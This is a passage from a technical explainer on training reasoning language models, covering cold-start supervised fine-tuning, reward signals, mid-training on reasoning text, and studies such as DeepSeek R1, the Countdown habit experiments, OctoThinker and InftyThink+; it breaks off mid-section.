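Contrary to a common account of R1, reinforcement learning would have had a signal without the cold-start data. R1-Zero started from the same base model as R1, without such data, and it learned the tags and became very good at maths. DeepSeek could make the cold-start data from R1-Zero's correct solutions only because that run had already worked.

The current edition of *DeepSeek-R1* describes the motivation for the supervised stage as "primarily product-driven". DeepSeek believed users would find the reasoning more intuitive and engaging if it read like a person's thoughts. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says it mostly reflects its engineers' choices. R1's conversational style is therefore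 poor evidence of what reinforcement learning produces by itself.

The original edition, from January 2025, also gives a technical reason. DeepSeek wanted to avoid an unstable early phase when reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model. The paper reports better performance than R1-Zero with carefully designed cold-start data. A supervised stage can thus reduce instability even when rewards are available from the beginning, though instability is a different problem from every sample scoring zero.

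### What changed at each stage

DeepSeek tested several intermediate versions of R1. Dev1 is the base model after cold-start fine-tuning, and Dev2 is Dev1 after the first stage of reinforcement learning. The base model scored 58.6 on IFEval, the test of following explicit instructions. R1-Zero fell to 46.6, while Dev1 rose to 71.7.

Its maths scores were lower than R1-Zero's:

| Model | Training from DeepSeek-V3-Base | AIME 2024, pass@1 |
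|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero at the start | None | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 77.9% |
| Dev1 | Cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0% |
| Dev2 | Cold-start fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 74.0% |

Dev1 scored 18.9 points below R1-Zero, and reinforcement learning then recovered 15.0 of those points. DeepSeek made Dev1 by fine-tuning the base model, not R1-Zero, so the gap isn't a decline in maths ability caused by fine-tuning. A few thousand examples raised the base model's score from 15.6% to 59.0%. This is a large gain from a short stage, but the examples contained solutions that R1-Zero had needed a long training run to find.

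The remaining gap between R1-Zero and Dev2 is small: 3.9 points, or slightly more than one of AIME 2024's 30 questions. DeepSeek averages 64 attempts at each question, which reduces the effect of chance in individual answers but doesn't add questions. The original edition also reported a lower score for R1-Zero, 71.0%, which would put Dev2 ahead.

Dev2's training also differed from R1-Zero's by adding a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. DeepSeek tested this reward on a seven-billion-parameter model that had been trained on the same cold-start data. The reward stopped the model's drift towards mixed languages, while maths scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

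The drift suggests that cold-start data can introduce a behavior without making it last. DeepSeek had removed mixed-language outputs from the examples, but without the extra reward, language mixing increased during later training. A tag format could also drift if the reward doesn't depend on it.

It is hard to say how much computation the supervised stage saved. The R1-Zero run used about 101,000 GPU-hours, while R1 used about 41,000, plus 5,000 to create the supervised data. But R1 depended on outputs from R1-Zero, so DeepSeek needed both runs. A developer who can get suitable examples from an existing model can skip the first run.

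### The second round of fine-tuning

DeepSeek then repeated the process on a much larger scale. It used Dev2 to generate several solutions to each question and kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other tasks.

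DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on this new set instead of continuing from Dev2, much as Zelikman and colleagues returned to the original GPT-J in every round. The final R1 therefore didn't inherit Dev1's parameters. The cold-start data influenced R1 through the solutions Dev2 wrote.

The larger set also taught the model when not to reason at length. DeepSeek had V3 write out its reasoning before the answer for some general tasks, but included no reasoning in the examples for simple messages such as "hello". A format reward that gives a point for tags in every response would encourage the model to reason even when replying to simple messages.

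After another stage of reinforcement learning, which included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 83.3 on IFEval. DeepSeek links the IFEval result to the instruction-following data in the last two stages. Cold-start fine-tuning accounts for much, but not all, of the improvement over R1-Zero on IFEval.

### How later models introduce reasoning

Most of the later recipes in Lambert's survey of reasoning models also start with supervised examples. Alibaba's large Qwen 3 models follow a sequence of stages similar to R1's. The smaller ones first train on a stronger model's outputs, then generate their own text and learn to match the probabilities the stronger model gives to each token. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking both have a supervised stage before reinforcement learning.

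The online retailer Shopee gives a fuller account of its method in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on its model CompassMax-V3-Thinking. Shopee collected prompts on maths, programming, shopping, conversation and several languages. It removed duplicates, harmful material and anything that overlapped with its test questions, then fine-tuned its base model on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1.

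Shopee then merged the parameters of this reasoning model with those of an existing model specialised in online shopping, because the company had no long worked solutions for shopping tasks and couldn't afford to train a specialised reasoning model from scratch. The weight given to the reasoning model strongly affected the result. Shopee then applied reinforcement learning, first on programming, maths and following instructions, and later also on shopping, software tool use and general questions.

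| Model | Date | How it gets its reasoning format |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | February 2025 | Reinforcement learning directly on a base model |
| Qwen 3, large models | April 2025 | Stages similar to R1's, starting with supervised examples |
| Qwen 3, small models | April 2025 | Outputs and token probabilities from a stronger model |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
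| CompassMax-V3-Thinking | December 2025 | SFT on R1-0528's solutions, merging, then reinforcement learning |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | April 2026 | SFT, then reinforcement learning |

Training on solutions from an existing reasoning model is much easier than repeating the R1-Zero run, and can make reinforcement learning unnecessary for some purposes. Lambert gives the example of OpenThinker3-7B, which reached strong results using only SFT on reasoning examples from Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

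Developers use supervised stages to teach knowledge, conversation and tool use as well as formats, so the popularity of these stages doesn't prove that a tag format requires one. Open-Reasoner-Zero didn't use one. Shopee says its cold-start stage affects how quickly reinforcement learning progresses and how well the model handles new kinds of tasks.

*Each Prompt Matters* reports that even after a supervised stage, some questions produced groups of samples that weren't useful because every sample had the same reward. Shopee removed questions that smaller models solved consistently and drew more samples for each remaining question, which reduced the rate of such groups by 17%. It also penalized excessive length and repetition, so equally correct or equally wrong answers could receive different scores. About 5% of groups still had identical rewards.

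Format rewards remain common after the supervised stage. Lambert lists Mistral's Magistral and Skywork's OR-1 among the models rewarded for closing their reasoning sections properly and giving answers that a program can extract. He describes these rewards as serving usability, separate from correctness.

Developers also have to decide when to stop the supervised stage. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* reports that the version with the highest test score is often not the best starting point for reinforcement learning, because it may already have drifted too far from the base model.

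## The Countdown experiment: seeding habits of reasoning in a model that lacked them

A developer can seed habits of reasoning as well as an output format. Some base models check their results and abandon dead ends in a fair share of their samples, while others hardly ever do, so a reward has little to reinforce in them. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied two base models of similar size for which the same reinforcement learning produced very different results. They then gave the weaker model the habits it lacked and repeated the training (*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*).

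### The same training, two different results

The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a set of numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A program can check the answer, and success depends more on searching through combinations than on knowing mathematics.

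Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with PPO for 250 steps, using four samples per prompt. A correct answer earned one point, and the correct format earned a bonus of 0.1. They chose PPO over GRPO because it was more stable across settings, although the two performed similarly.

The two models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's outputs became much longer and its accuracy rose. Qwen ended at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

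Unlike the model in the graph task, Llama solved some puzzles, so training had successes to reinforce. The researchers suspected that Llama's samples lacked the habits that would have let it search longer and solve more.

### Four habits, and when a reward strengthens them

They counted four behaviours that depart from working straight through to an answer. The examples in this table apply them to the puzzle above:

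| Behaviour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a result | 8 × 4 is 32, which matches the target |
| Backtracking | Dropping an approach that isn't working | Adding all four gives 62, so try multiplying instead |
| Subgoal setting | Choosing an intermediate step to aim for | First make a small number from 25 and 30 |
| Backward chaining | Working back from the target | 32 is 8 × 4, so make 8 from the other three numbers |

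GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, counted how often each behaviour occurred in each output. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than 20 times Qwen's size. Backtracking was uncommon even in the 70B model. A larger model therefore doesn't necessarily have the habits a developer wants.

Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout training. The counts may miss some of Qwen's later checking. At first it would write that a product was too high, but towards the end it often just tried one combination after another until it found the answer, checking them without writing anything that a labelling model could count.

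The one-logit model from earlier can show why a useful habit may stay rare. Let h be the share of samples that contain the habit, a the success rate of those samples, and b the success rate of the others. With one point for a right answer, the expected reward is ha + (1 − h)b. If a single logit controls h, the gradient with respect to that logit is

h(1 − h)(a − b)

A format reward is the special case where a = 1 and b = 0, which gives the earlier p(1 − p). For a habit of reasoning, the gradient also depends on how much the habit helps. If a habit raises the success rate from 0.3 to 0.6 but appears in only one sample in a thousand, the gradient is 0.0003. If the same habit appears in half of the samples, the gradient is 0.075, or 250 times as large.

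The formula treats a and b as fixed, although a real model can get better at using a habit as it practises. Under the formula, the accuracy reward doesn't reinforce a habit that makes no difference to success, however common the habit is, and a habit that lowers success becomes rarer.

### Fine-tuning on solutions that show the habits

To raise h before reinforcement learning, Gandhi and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that used particular habits. They made five datasets. One used only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other habit, and the last used all four habits. For each dataset, they told Claude not to use any other habits, so it was not supposed to verify its answers in the backtracking-only set.

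Each dataset covered 1,200 puzzles, 1,000 for training and 200 for evaluation. The researchers fine-tuned both base models on the training solutions for five passes, then applied the same reinforcement learning as before. Both improved substantially, and Llama now matched or exceeded the original Qwen. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples had therefore removed the difference between the two models on this task.

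All five datasets included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether verification or another habit would have been enough without it. The researchers also didn't vary how many times a solution backtracks.

### Empty reasoning and wrong answers

Fine-tuning on these solutions could have helped for reasons unrelated to the habits. It also taught the model how to lay out a Countdown answer, and it encouraged longer outputs, which give a model more computation before it commits to an answer. The correct solutions might also have taught it how to solve the puzzles directly. Gandhi and colleagues made three more datasets to test these explanations:

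| Fine-tuning data | Explanation it tests | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with all four habits | Habits help | Llama matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Solutions with empty reasoning | Layout is enough | About 30 to 35% |
| Placeholder tokens, as long as the real reasoning | Longer output is enough | About 30 to 35% |
| All four habits, wrong answers only | Answers must be right | As good as with correct solutions |

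When the fine-tuning examples contained empty reasoning or placeholder tokens, Llama's results stayed close to those of the original model, so neither the layout nor the extra length was enough to improve them. Empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it had started with, as one would expect after fine-tuning on examples that go straight to an answer.

More surprisingly, Llama learned just as well from solutions that used all four habits but never reached the target as from correct ones. A failed solution can still show how to try a combination, notice that it fails and move on. Fine-tuning makes this approach common, and the accuracy reward can then favour attempts where it leads to a right answer.

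Developers still have reason to check the answers in their seed data. In Countdown, a solution can contain correct arithmetic and sensible decisions and still miss the target, and the model gets plenty of feedback afterwards. In another subject, a wrong answer may come from a false statement that fine-tuning would also teach. STaR had the opposite problem, with correct answers reached through bad reasoning, so in both experiments the final answer was a poor guide to whether the reasoning was worth imitating.

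These controls distinguish the output format from the reasoning itself, either of which a developer may need to seed. A model can learn to open and close a think section without writing anything useful in it and still earn the full format reward. Both the format and the useful habits have to appear in the model's samples.

Models can also have the reverse problem of giving answers that software can't read. *TRACE* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on diagnostic tasks. The model gave readable decisions 68% of the time after reinforcement learning alone and 100% of the time when supervised fine-tuning came first.

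### Which habits training kept

When Llama started reinforcement learning with all four habits, backtracking and verification became more frequent, while subgoal setting and backward chaining became less frequent. The researchers had not rewarded any habit separately, so the changes presumably reflect how much each habit helped the model solve puzzles.

Subgoal setting and backward chaining did persist when the seed data paired one of them with backtracking and no other habit. A habit's value may depend on what else the model can do. Working backwards from 32 narrows the search, but this helps less when a model can quickly try and check many combinations. Outputs were also limited to 1,024 tokens, so tokens spent on planning left fewer for attempts. Gandhi and colleagues did not test either explanation.

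A developer who doesn't know which habits suit a task can therefore include several and let training select among them. But training favors only the habits that help with the tasks it includes. Subgoal setting might be more useful in programming than in Countdown, for example, and a model trained only on Countdown could lose it. A developer who wants to keep a habit for other purposes needs to include training tasks that reward it.

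### Seeding through pretraining text

Claude's solutions were all about Countdown, so Llama might have learned little more than a strategy for that puzzle. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues instead seeded the habits by continuing Llama's pretraining on text from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They then applied reinforcement learning on Countdown.

They first had Qwen-2.5-32B look for the four behaviours in 200,000 documents sampled from OpenWebMath and a similar collection, FineMath. Backtracking and verification were infrequent even in these texts, perhaps partly because people often publish a finished solution without their failed attempts.

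The researchers then made two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents that showed the behaviours and the other from documents that showed very little of them. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets in the same layout, with a question, a first-person line of thought and an answer, each inside its own tags. The sets still differed in how much useful reasoning they contained.

After reinforcement learning, the Llama model trained on the first set performed about as well as Qwen. The model trained on the second set improved only a little and behaved much like the original Llama. This comparison is the experiment's clearest evidence on tags, because both models had seen the same tagged layout but only the first had also seen plenty of backtracking and verification inside it.

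Only the first set's rewriting instructions asked for the target behaviours, so Qwen may have added reasoning that the original web pages lacked. The experiment shows that a model can learn the habits from general mathematical text and use them on a new task, but not that filtering web pages would be enough. Having a Qwen model write the text doesn't by itself explain why Llama caught up with Qwen, since the same model also wrote the unsuccessful set.

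### Adding reasoning text late in pretraining

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked with the same version of Llama on a much larger scale. They trained it further on billions of tokens of mathematical text, a stage called mid-training because it comes between pretraining and training on specific tasks. They then trained it with GRPO on 8,000 competition problems and compared the results with Qwen2.5-3B.

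Without mid-training, Llama gained little from GRPO, and on grade-school problems it got worse. The model had learned to produce the box for the final answer without the reasoning that should come before it, and its outputs usually began with the box and then repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

In experiments with 20 billion tokens each, the improvement after reinforcement learning depended heavily on the kind of mathematical text used. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a carefully refined collection of mathematical web pages, led to large improvements. FineMath-4plus led to only small ones, and the model still began with an empty box and then repeated itself.

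Wang and colleagues also replaced a tenth of the web text with questions and worked solutions. Short solutions from MegaMath-QA did not further improve performance after reinforcement learning. Long solutions, which could include reflection and backtracking, improved it greatly but also made training unstable. Outputs suddenly became much longer and accuracy fell. Adding a small amount of instruction-following text helped performance but did not prevent this collapse.

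A more detailed template, which described a user and an assistant and asked for a boxed answer, slowed the growth in output length during reinforcement learning, but accuracy still declined later. The researchers then limited outputs to 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps, 4,096 until step 320 and 8,192 until step 400. With this schedule, training remained stable and scores kept improving. Long examples can thus give a model both useful habits and a tendency to write too much, which a developer may need to control while reinforcing the habits.

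The final OctoThinker models went through 200 billion tokens of mostly web text and code, followed by 20 billion tokens with more worked solutions. At this last stage, the researchers trained separate versions on long solutions, short solutions and a mixture:

| Three-billion-parameter model | Average on four maths benchmarks before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
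| Original Llama | 10.6 | Well below Qwen |
| OctoThinker, long solutions | 23.5 | About level with Qwen |
| OctoThinker, short solutions | 25.5 | Slightly below Qwen |
| OctoThinker, mixture | 27.3 | Slightly below Qwen |

The version trained on long solutions had the lowest starting score of the three OctoThinker models, yet it did best after reinforcement learning. The final differences were small, and with one-billion-parameter models the long version came slightly behind. Still, a test score before reinforcement learning doesn't measure everything that matters for learning from rewards. Wang and colleagues also found that models with 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training had similar scores at first, but the one with 100 billion did better after reinforcement learning.

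OctoThinker can't show how much of the benefit came from habits of reasoning, because the added text also taught mathematics and the layout of questions and answers. The researchers left separating format from content to future work. Gandhi and colleagues' two tagged datasets separate them better, but on a single puzzle and with very little text. Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that text added before reinforcement learning can determine how much a model gains from that training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) examines how early in pretraining rewards become useful.

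Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, made a comparison that helps separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of additional text. They had a stronger model insert thoughts into ordinary pretraining documents and trained Llama-3-8B on the result. They then improved its thoughts with reinforcement learning, using a judge to check whether the model continued each document well. After a final round of reinforcement learning on maths problems, the model averaged 0.38 on five reasoning benchmarks, compared with 0.12 when that final round started from the base model. The full method also scored more than twice as high as mid-training on the raw text. This suggests that the inserted thoughts contributed something the documents alone did not, although the extra round of reinforcement learning may account for part of the gain.

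### Does the result hold for larger models?

The Countdown experiment used reinforcement learning on models of only three billion parameters. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, mid-trained seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, using about 27 billion tokens of web text, conversations and worked solutions in maths, programming and science. All seven improved at maths and programming. The table gives averages across maths, programming and science for three of the models:

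| Base model | Original | After mid-training | After mid-training and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 | 21.1 | 29.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.2 | 25.1 | 35.1 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 11.2 | 29.5 | 41.8 |

The researchers also applied reinforcement learning directly to these three base models and to Nemotron-H-8B. The first three made some progress on easier maths problems and programming but stayed near zero on AIME. Nemotron-H made moderate progress on AIME, perhaps because its pretraining had included stronger mathematical material. Skipping mid-training lowered Granite's final maths score by about 37 points.

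The comparison in *PRISM* probably exaggerates how badly base models respond to rewards, because some of their failures may come from questions that were too hard for them. Runwal and colleagues chose the maths questions by testing the mid-trained Granite model and keeping those it solved exactly once in 16 attempts. The original base models were much weaker, so most of their groups of sampled answers would have contained no correct ones. Zeng and colleagues used easier questions and roughly doubled the score of Llama-3.1-8B without mid-training.

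*PRISM* directly compared reinforcement learning with and without mid-training only in models with seven or eight billion parameters, because its 24-billion-parameter model received reinforcement learning only after mid-training. The comparison extends the evidence beyond Countdown and three-billion-parameter models, but it doesn't identify the habits responsible. Mid-training on worked solutions can teach facts, methods and formats at the same time, and *PRISM* has no control like the empty reasoning or wrong answers in the Countdown experiment.

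## Runs with and without cold-start fine-tuning

Most recent recipes for reasoning models start with supervised examples, so they don't show what happens without them. Two studies from 2026 compared training with and without a supervised stage, on tasks where the model works in a fixed format. In one, both attempts to train without the stage collapsed. In the other, the model scored slightly higher without it, but some runs broke down and produced unusable output.

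### Reasoning in several rounds

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, trained models to reason in several short rounds instead of one long output. When a model writes a token, it refers back to all the earlier ones, so the cost of an output grows roughly with the square of its length. A long output can also reach the length limit before the model gets to an answer. The protocol avoids both problems by having the model replace its earlier reasoning with a summary:

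1. The model receives the question and reasons between think tags.
2. It then gives a final answer or, if it needs more time, writes a summary of its progress between summary tags.
3. After a summary, software starts a new round whose prompt contains only the question and that summary.
4. The model continues from there and again ends with either an answer or an updated summary.

The researchers built the examples from a public set of about 114,000 worked solutions. They cut the reasoning into pieces of at most 6,000 tokens and had a second model summarise each piece. This second model saw only the current piece and the previous summary, because the trained model would have only these to work from. The researchers then ran SFT for three passes over the examples.

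In the GRPO stage that followed, the model drew eight samples per question and could use up to five rounds in each. In the basic version, a correct final answer earned one point. All the rounds of a sample shared the same advantage, so a useful early summary got credit for the answer it led to. The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks and one science benchmark:

| Model and format | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
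|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, one long output | 41.7 | 47.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, several rounds | 44.1 | 54.0 |
| 4 billion parameters, one long output | 53.8 | 57.1 |
| 4 billion parameters, several rounds | 53.7 | 58.7 |

The smaller model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the larger one was a base model. Reinforcement learning helped both models more when they worked in rounds than when they wrote a single output. Part of this advantage may come from a larger token allowance, because in testing the models could write up to ten rounds of 8,000 tokens each, compared with 32,000 tokens in a single output.

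Yan and colleagues also tested the smaller model with its summaries replaced by ones from the model that had summarised the training examples. Before reinforcement learning, the replacements raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4%, but afterwards they lowered it from 50.9% to 48.4%. Accuracy on two other maths benchmarks changed in the same directions. Fine-tuning taught the model to write summaries in the right place, and reinforcement learning taught it to write summaries that it could use well itself.

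### Training without the supervised stage

Yan and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning without the supervised stage. Reward and accuracy rose during the first half of training and then fell sharply. Near the end, the model's choice of tokens became much more random. A second run with the same settings collapsed in the same way. The reward rose steadily when training included the supervised stage.

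The researchers explain that a model without cold-start fine-tuning seldom writes usable summaries, so rewards are sparse and the updates mostly reflect noise. This explanation doesn't fit the early improvement well, since that improvement shows the model was earning rewards and learning from them. The captions also label these runs "vanilla RL", the paper's term for training with one long output. If the runs used that format, they show that a supervised stage can stabilise ordinary reasoning training, but they don't test whether a model could learn the rounds from rewards alone.

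Reinforcement learning without cold-start fine-tuning probably still couldn't teach the model to write summaries. The prompt contains only the question and doesn't mention summaries. The researchers also added the summary tags to the vocabulary as new tokens, so the model could not have learned when to use them in pretraining. Without fine-tuning, it would therefore almost never write a summary. It could still earn the reward by answering in the first round, so training would reinforce its single-round answers and leave summaries as rare as before.

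### A search agent that learned either way

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports a different result for FactAgent, a model that answers questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. At each step, the model reasons inside think tags and then either searches, adds facts from the latest result to a list, or answers. It must write the action as a JSON object, which is structured text that software can read.

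The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. For the supervised stage, the researchers sampled outputs from this same model and kept 600 that reached the right answer, recorded at least some facts and followed the JSON format exactly. They trained on these for two passes. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over about 52,000 questions from seven benchmarks:

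| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.9 |
| SFT on 600 examples | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.2 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 49.5 |

The main text calls the last two results comparable, while the appendix says the version with SFT underperforms. With so many questions, the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.7 points, but two runs with different random seeds might differ by as much. The version with SFT also did slightly better on two of the seven benchmarks, so the gap is weak evidence that fine-tuning hurt performance.

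The difference in stability may matter more to a developer. Reinforcement learning without SFT occasionally collapsed, after which the model wrote garbled JSON that the software could not execute. The researchers never saw this after SFT. They don't say how many runs they made, so a developer can't estimate how often to expect a collapse.

### Why the results differ

FactAgent's format was much closer to what its model already produced. The prompt described the three actions and included a worked example, and the model had probably seen a lot of JSON in earlier training. It scored 34.9 before any further training, so it could already complete many searches. The 600 examples came from the model itself, so it could learn to produce valid actions more consistently but could learn little new from them. The summary protocol, in contrast, used new tags that the prompt didn't describe.

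Format errors can also do more harm when a task takes several actions. FactAgent took about four actions per question early in training. Suppose each action is valid with probability v and one invalid action ruins the attempt. All four actions are valid with probability v⁴, which is 0.96 at v = 0.99, 0.41 at v = 0.8 and only 0.06 at v = 0.5. A moderate drop in formatting accuracy can therefore remove most of the successes that training depends on.

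FactAgent's collapses may have been hard to reverse because GRPO has no successful sample to reinforce when every sample for a question contains broken JSON. FactAgent's training also penalized invalid actions, but a penalty only makes the model less likely to repeat what it wrote and doesn't give it a valid action to learn from. A supervised stage makes valid actions more likely at the start, so their rate would have to drop further before every sample fails.

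A model that makes an error in a plain tag format can still earn the accuracy reward if the grading program can find the answer, so a developer can more safely try a template and reinforcement learning first, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. For a long sequence of tool calls, even a model that knows the format may benefit from a short supervised stage.

### How much backtracking should the examples contain?

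Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also help when the model already knows the format but can't solve the task. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on puzzles with and without SFT first. They call reinforcement learning without SFT "cold-start RL". The reward was 0.1 for using the think and answer tags correctly and 0.9 for a correct answer.

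With reinforcement learning alone, the reward on Sudoku stayed at 0.1. The model had learned to produce the tags but solved no puzzles, so its samples all earned the same reward.

Cai and colleagues then wrote a program to create examples with a chosen number of backtracks. For Sudoku and Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle that Gandhi and colleagues used, the program started from a correct solution and inserted wrong turns, each followed by a return to the right path. For Arc 1D, where the model has to find the rule that turns one row of numbers into another, it tried a wrong rule before the right one. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning:

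| Task | Untrained model | Trained, examples without backtracks | Trained, best number of backtracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 1.8% | 90.8% | 90.8% (none) |
| Countdown | 0.4% | 38.9% | 69.7% (one) |
| Sudoku | 0% | 14.4% | 28.9% (five) |

The researchers conclude that harder tasks need more backtracking in the examples. This is plausible, because a model with more possibilities to search is more likely to take a wrong turn and need to recover. But the pattern rests on three tasks and one small model. More backtracking isn't always better, even on a hard task. Sudoku training broke down with ten backtracks as well as with one, so a developer would have to test several amounts.

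Each wrong turn adds text to an example, so training on examples with more backtracks also teaches the model to write longer outputs, which take up more of the length limit. Gandhi and colleagues found that extra length alone did not help on Countdown, so length is unlikely to explain the gain there, but nobody has ruled it out for Sudoku.

As in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, the Countdown examples did not need correct final answers. Cai and colleagues took correct and incorrect solutions from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and the two sets led to similar rewards by the end of reinforcement learning.

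The reasoning did have to be about the right puzzle. When the researchers paired each question with the solution to a different one, the trained models scored 0.0% on all three tasks. The examples still had the right tags and the best number of backtracks, but the models had learned to write solutions unrelated to the question. Reinforcement learning could not undo this, probably because almost no sample addressed the question well enough to earn the accuracy reward. It is easy to mismatch questions and solutions when assembling a dataset, and a format check won't detect the error.

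### Compressing a reinforcement learning run into 1,000 examples

The number of examples varies widely between studies. FactAgent used 600, while the summary protocol used about 114,000 worked solutions but may not have needed that many. In the NarrativeQA experiment, 1% of the labelled inputs was nearly enough. The right number depends partly on how useful each example is to the particular model.

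In *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-Tuning in R1-Style Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on sets of up to about 1,000 examples, then applied reinforcement learning on two tasks, MATH and Knights and Knaves. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle in which some people always tell the truth and the others always lie, and the model has to work out who is who.

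On the logic puzzles, a model fine-tuned on 846 long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 started below 5% accuracy but rose above 80% during reinforcement learning, well ahead of Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen. On MATH, fine-tuning on 690 similar solutions gave a worse starting point, reducing accuracy from 23.8% to 18.4%, and the model then learned slightly more slowly than one with no supervised stage. Fine-tuning on short reference solutions slowed learning much more.

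To explain this, Chen and colleagues estimate how much a single example should help. Let Ψ be the model's accuracy on a set of test questions. An SFT step on an example output y for question x moves the parameters a small distance along ∇ log π(y|x). To a first approximation, the change in accuracy is proportional to

V(y) = ∇Ψ · ∇ log π(y|x)

The dot product is large when making the example more likely also improves the model's accuracy. It can be close to zero for a correct solution if most of the gradient goes into imitating an unfamiliar style. Because V depends on the current parameters, the same solution can help one model and do little for another. The approximation holds for small steps near the start of training, and the researchers call the analysis hypothetical.

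They also show, under their assumptions, that reinforcement learning tends to make a model produce outputs with higher values of V. This suggested a method they call re-distillation. They trained the base model with reinforcement learning, had the trained model solve questions from its training set, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on those solutions. With 1,000 solutions to the logic puzzles, the fresh copy matched the trained model with no reinforcement learning of its own. It also outscored DeepSeek-V3-0324, a far larger model. They report that re-distillation matched reinforcement learning on three datasets, with models from the Qwen and Llama families.

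The 1,000 examples can replace a run that needed many more samples because each example carries more information. A worked solution gives the model a target at every token, whereas a reward of 0 or 1 conveys at most one bit per sample, and far less when success is rare. At a success rate of 0.0001, it conveys about 0.0015 bits on average. Reinforcement learning needs its many samples to find out which outputs work. Fine-tuning on a small set of those outputs can then train another copy of the model to produce them.

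Re-distillation can't replace the first run, because that run has to succeed before there is anything to copy. It is useful for transferring what a model has learned to a fresh copy, and Chen and colleagues used it to combine the results of two separate runs. DeepSeek did something similar when it turned R1-Zero's solutions into cold-start data for R1.

Cai and colleagues tested whether a second round of reinforcement learning adds anything. They trained models on eight puzzle tasks, fine-tuned fresh copies on the trained models' correct solutions, and applied reinforcement learning again. The new models beat the first ones on six tasks but did worse on Sudoku and Countdown, where fine-tuning on short solutions may not have encouraged enough searching. Since the new models benefited from two rounds of reinforcement learning, the gains can't be credited to the supervised stage alone.

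### How fine-tuning can reduce variety

Fine-tuning makes the example outputs more likely and other outputs less likely. If the dataset has one answer per question, the loss is lowest when the model gives all its probability to that answer. A short fine-tuning stage ends long before this point, but it can still leave the model writing nearly every solution in the style of the examples.

Cold-start fine-tuning can make a better method so rare that reinforcement learning seldom samples it. Suppose that 20% of a base model's samples use a method that often works, and that fine-tuning on examples of another method reduces this share to 0.2%. The chance that a group of 16 samples contains the first method falls from 0.97 to 0.03. In the earlier formula for a habit of reasoning, the gradient is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the habit's share of the samples. Here h(1 − h) falls from 0.16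 to 0.002, so reinforcement learning would strengthen the better method about 80 times more slowly.

The slower learning on MATH may be a case of this, although the examples could have been unhelpful for other reasons. Chen and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning changes a model's initial token probabilities less easily than SFT does. A style introduced by fine-tuning may therefore persist through later training even if it isn't the best one.

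The developer wants every sample to have the same tag layout, but with different reasoning inside it. In Yan and colleagues' runs, randomness increased sharply when training collapsed and stayed low in the stable run, so more randomness isn't always better.

One remedy is to change the fine-tuning loss. GEM is a method of this kind, which encourages the model to keep its probabilities spread out while it learns the examples. A simple loss shows the general idea. Suppose that all the examples use one style, to which the model gives probability p. Ordinary SFT maximises log p and so pushes p towards 1. If the developer instead maximises

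log p + λ · H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the choice between this style and all others, p stops rising earlier. With λ = 0.5, it settles at about 0.90. A group of 16 samples then has a 0.81 chance of containing at least one solution in another style.

If the same loss were applied to the tags, the model would omit them about 10% of the time. A developer could avoid this by applying the entropy term only to the tokens between the tags and training the tags with the ordinary loss. The example involves only one choice, so λ would need to be set separately for a real model.

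### Examples with varied reasoning

A developer can also keep the ordinary loss and vary the examples. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most supervised datasets contain too few ways of reasoning. Their method, Tailor, builds a varied set around the mistakes of the model in training:

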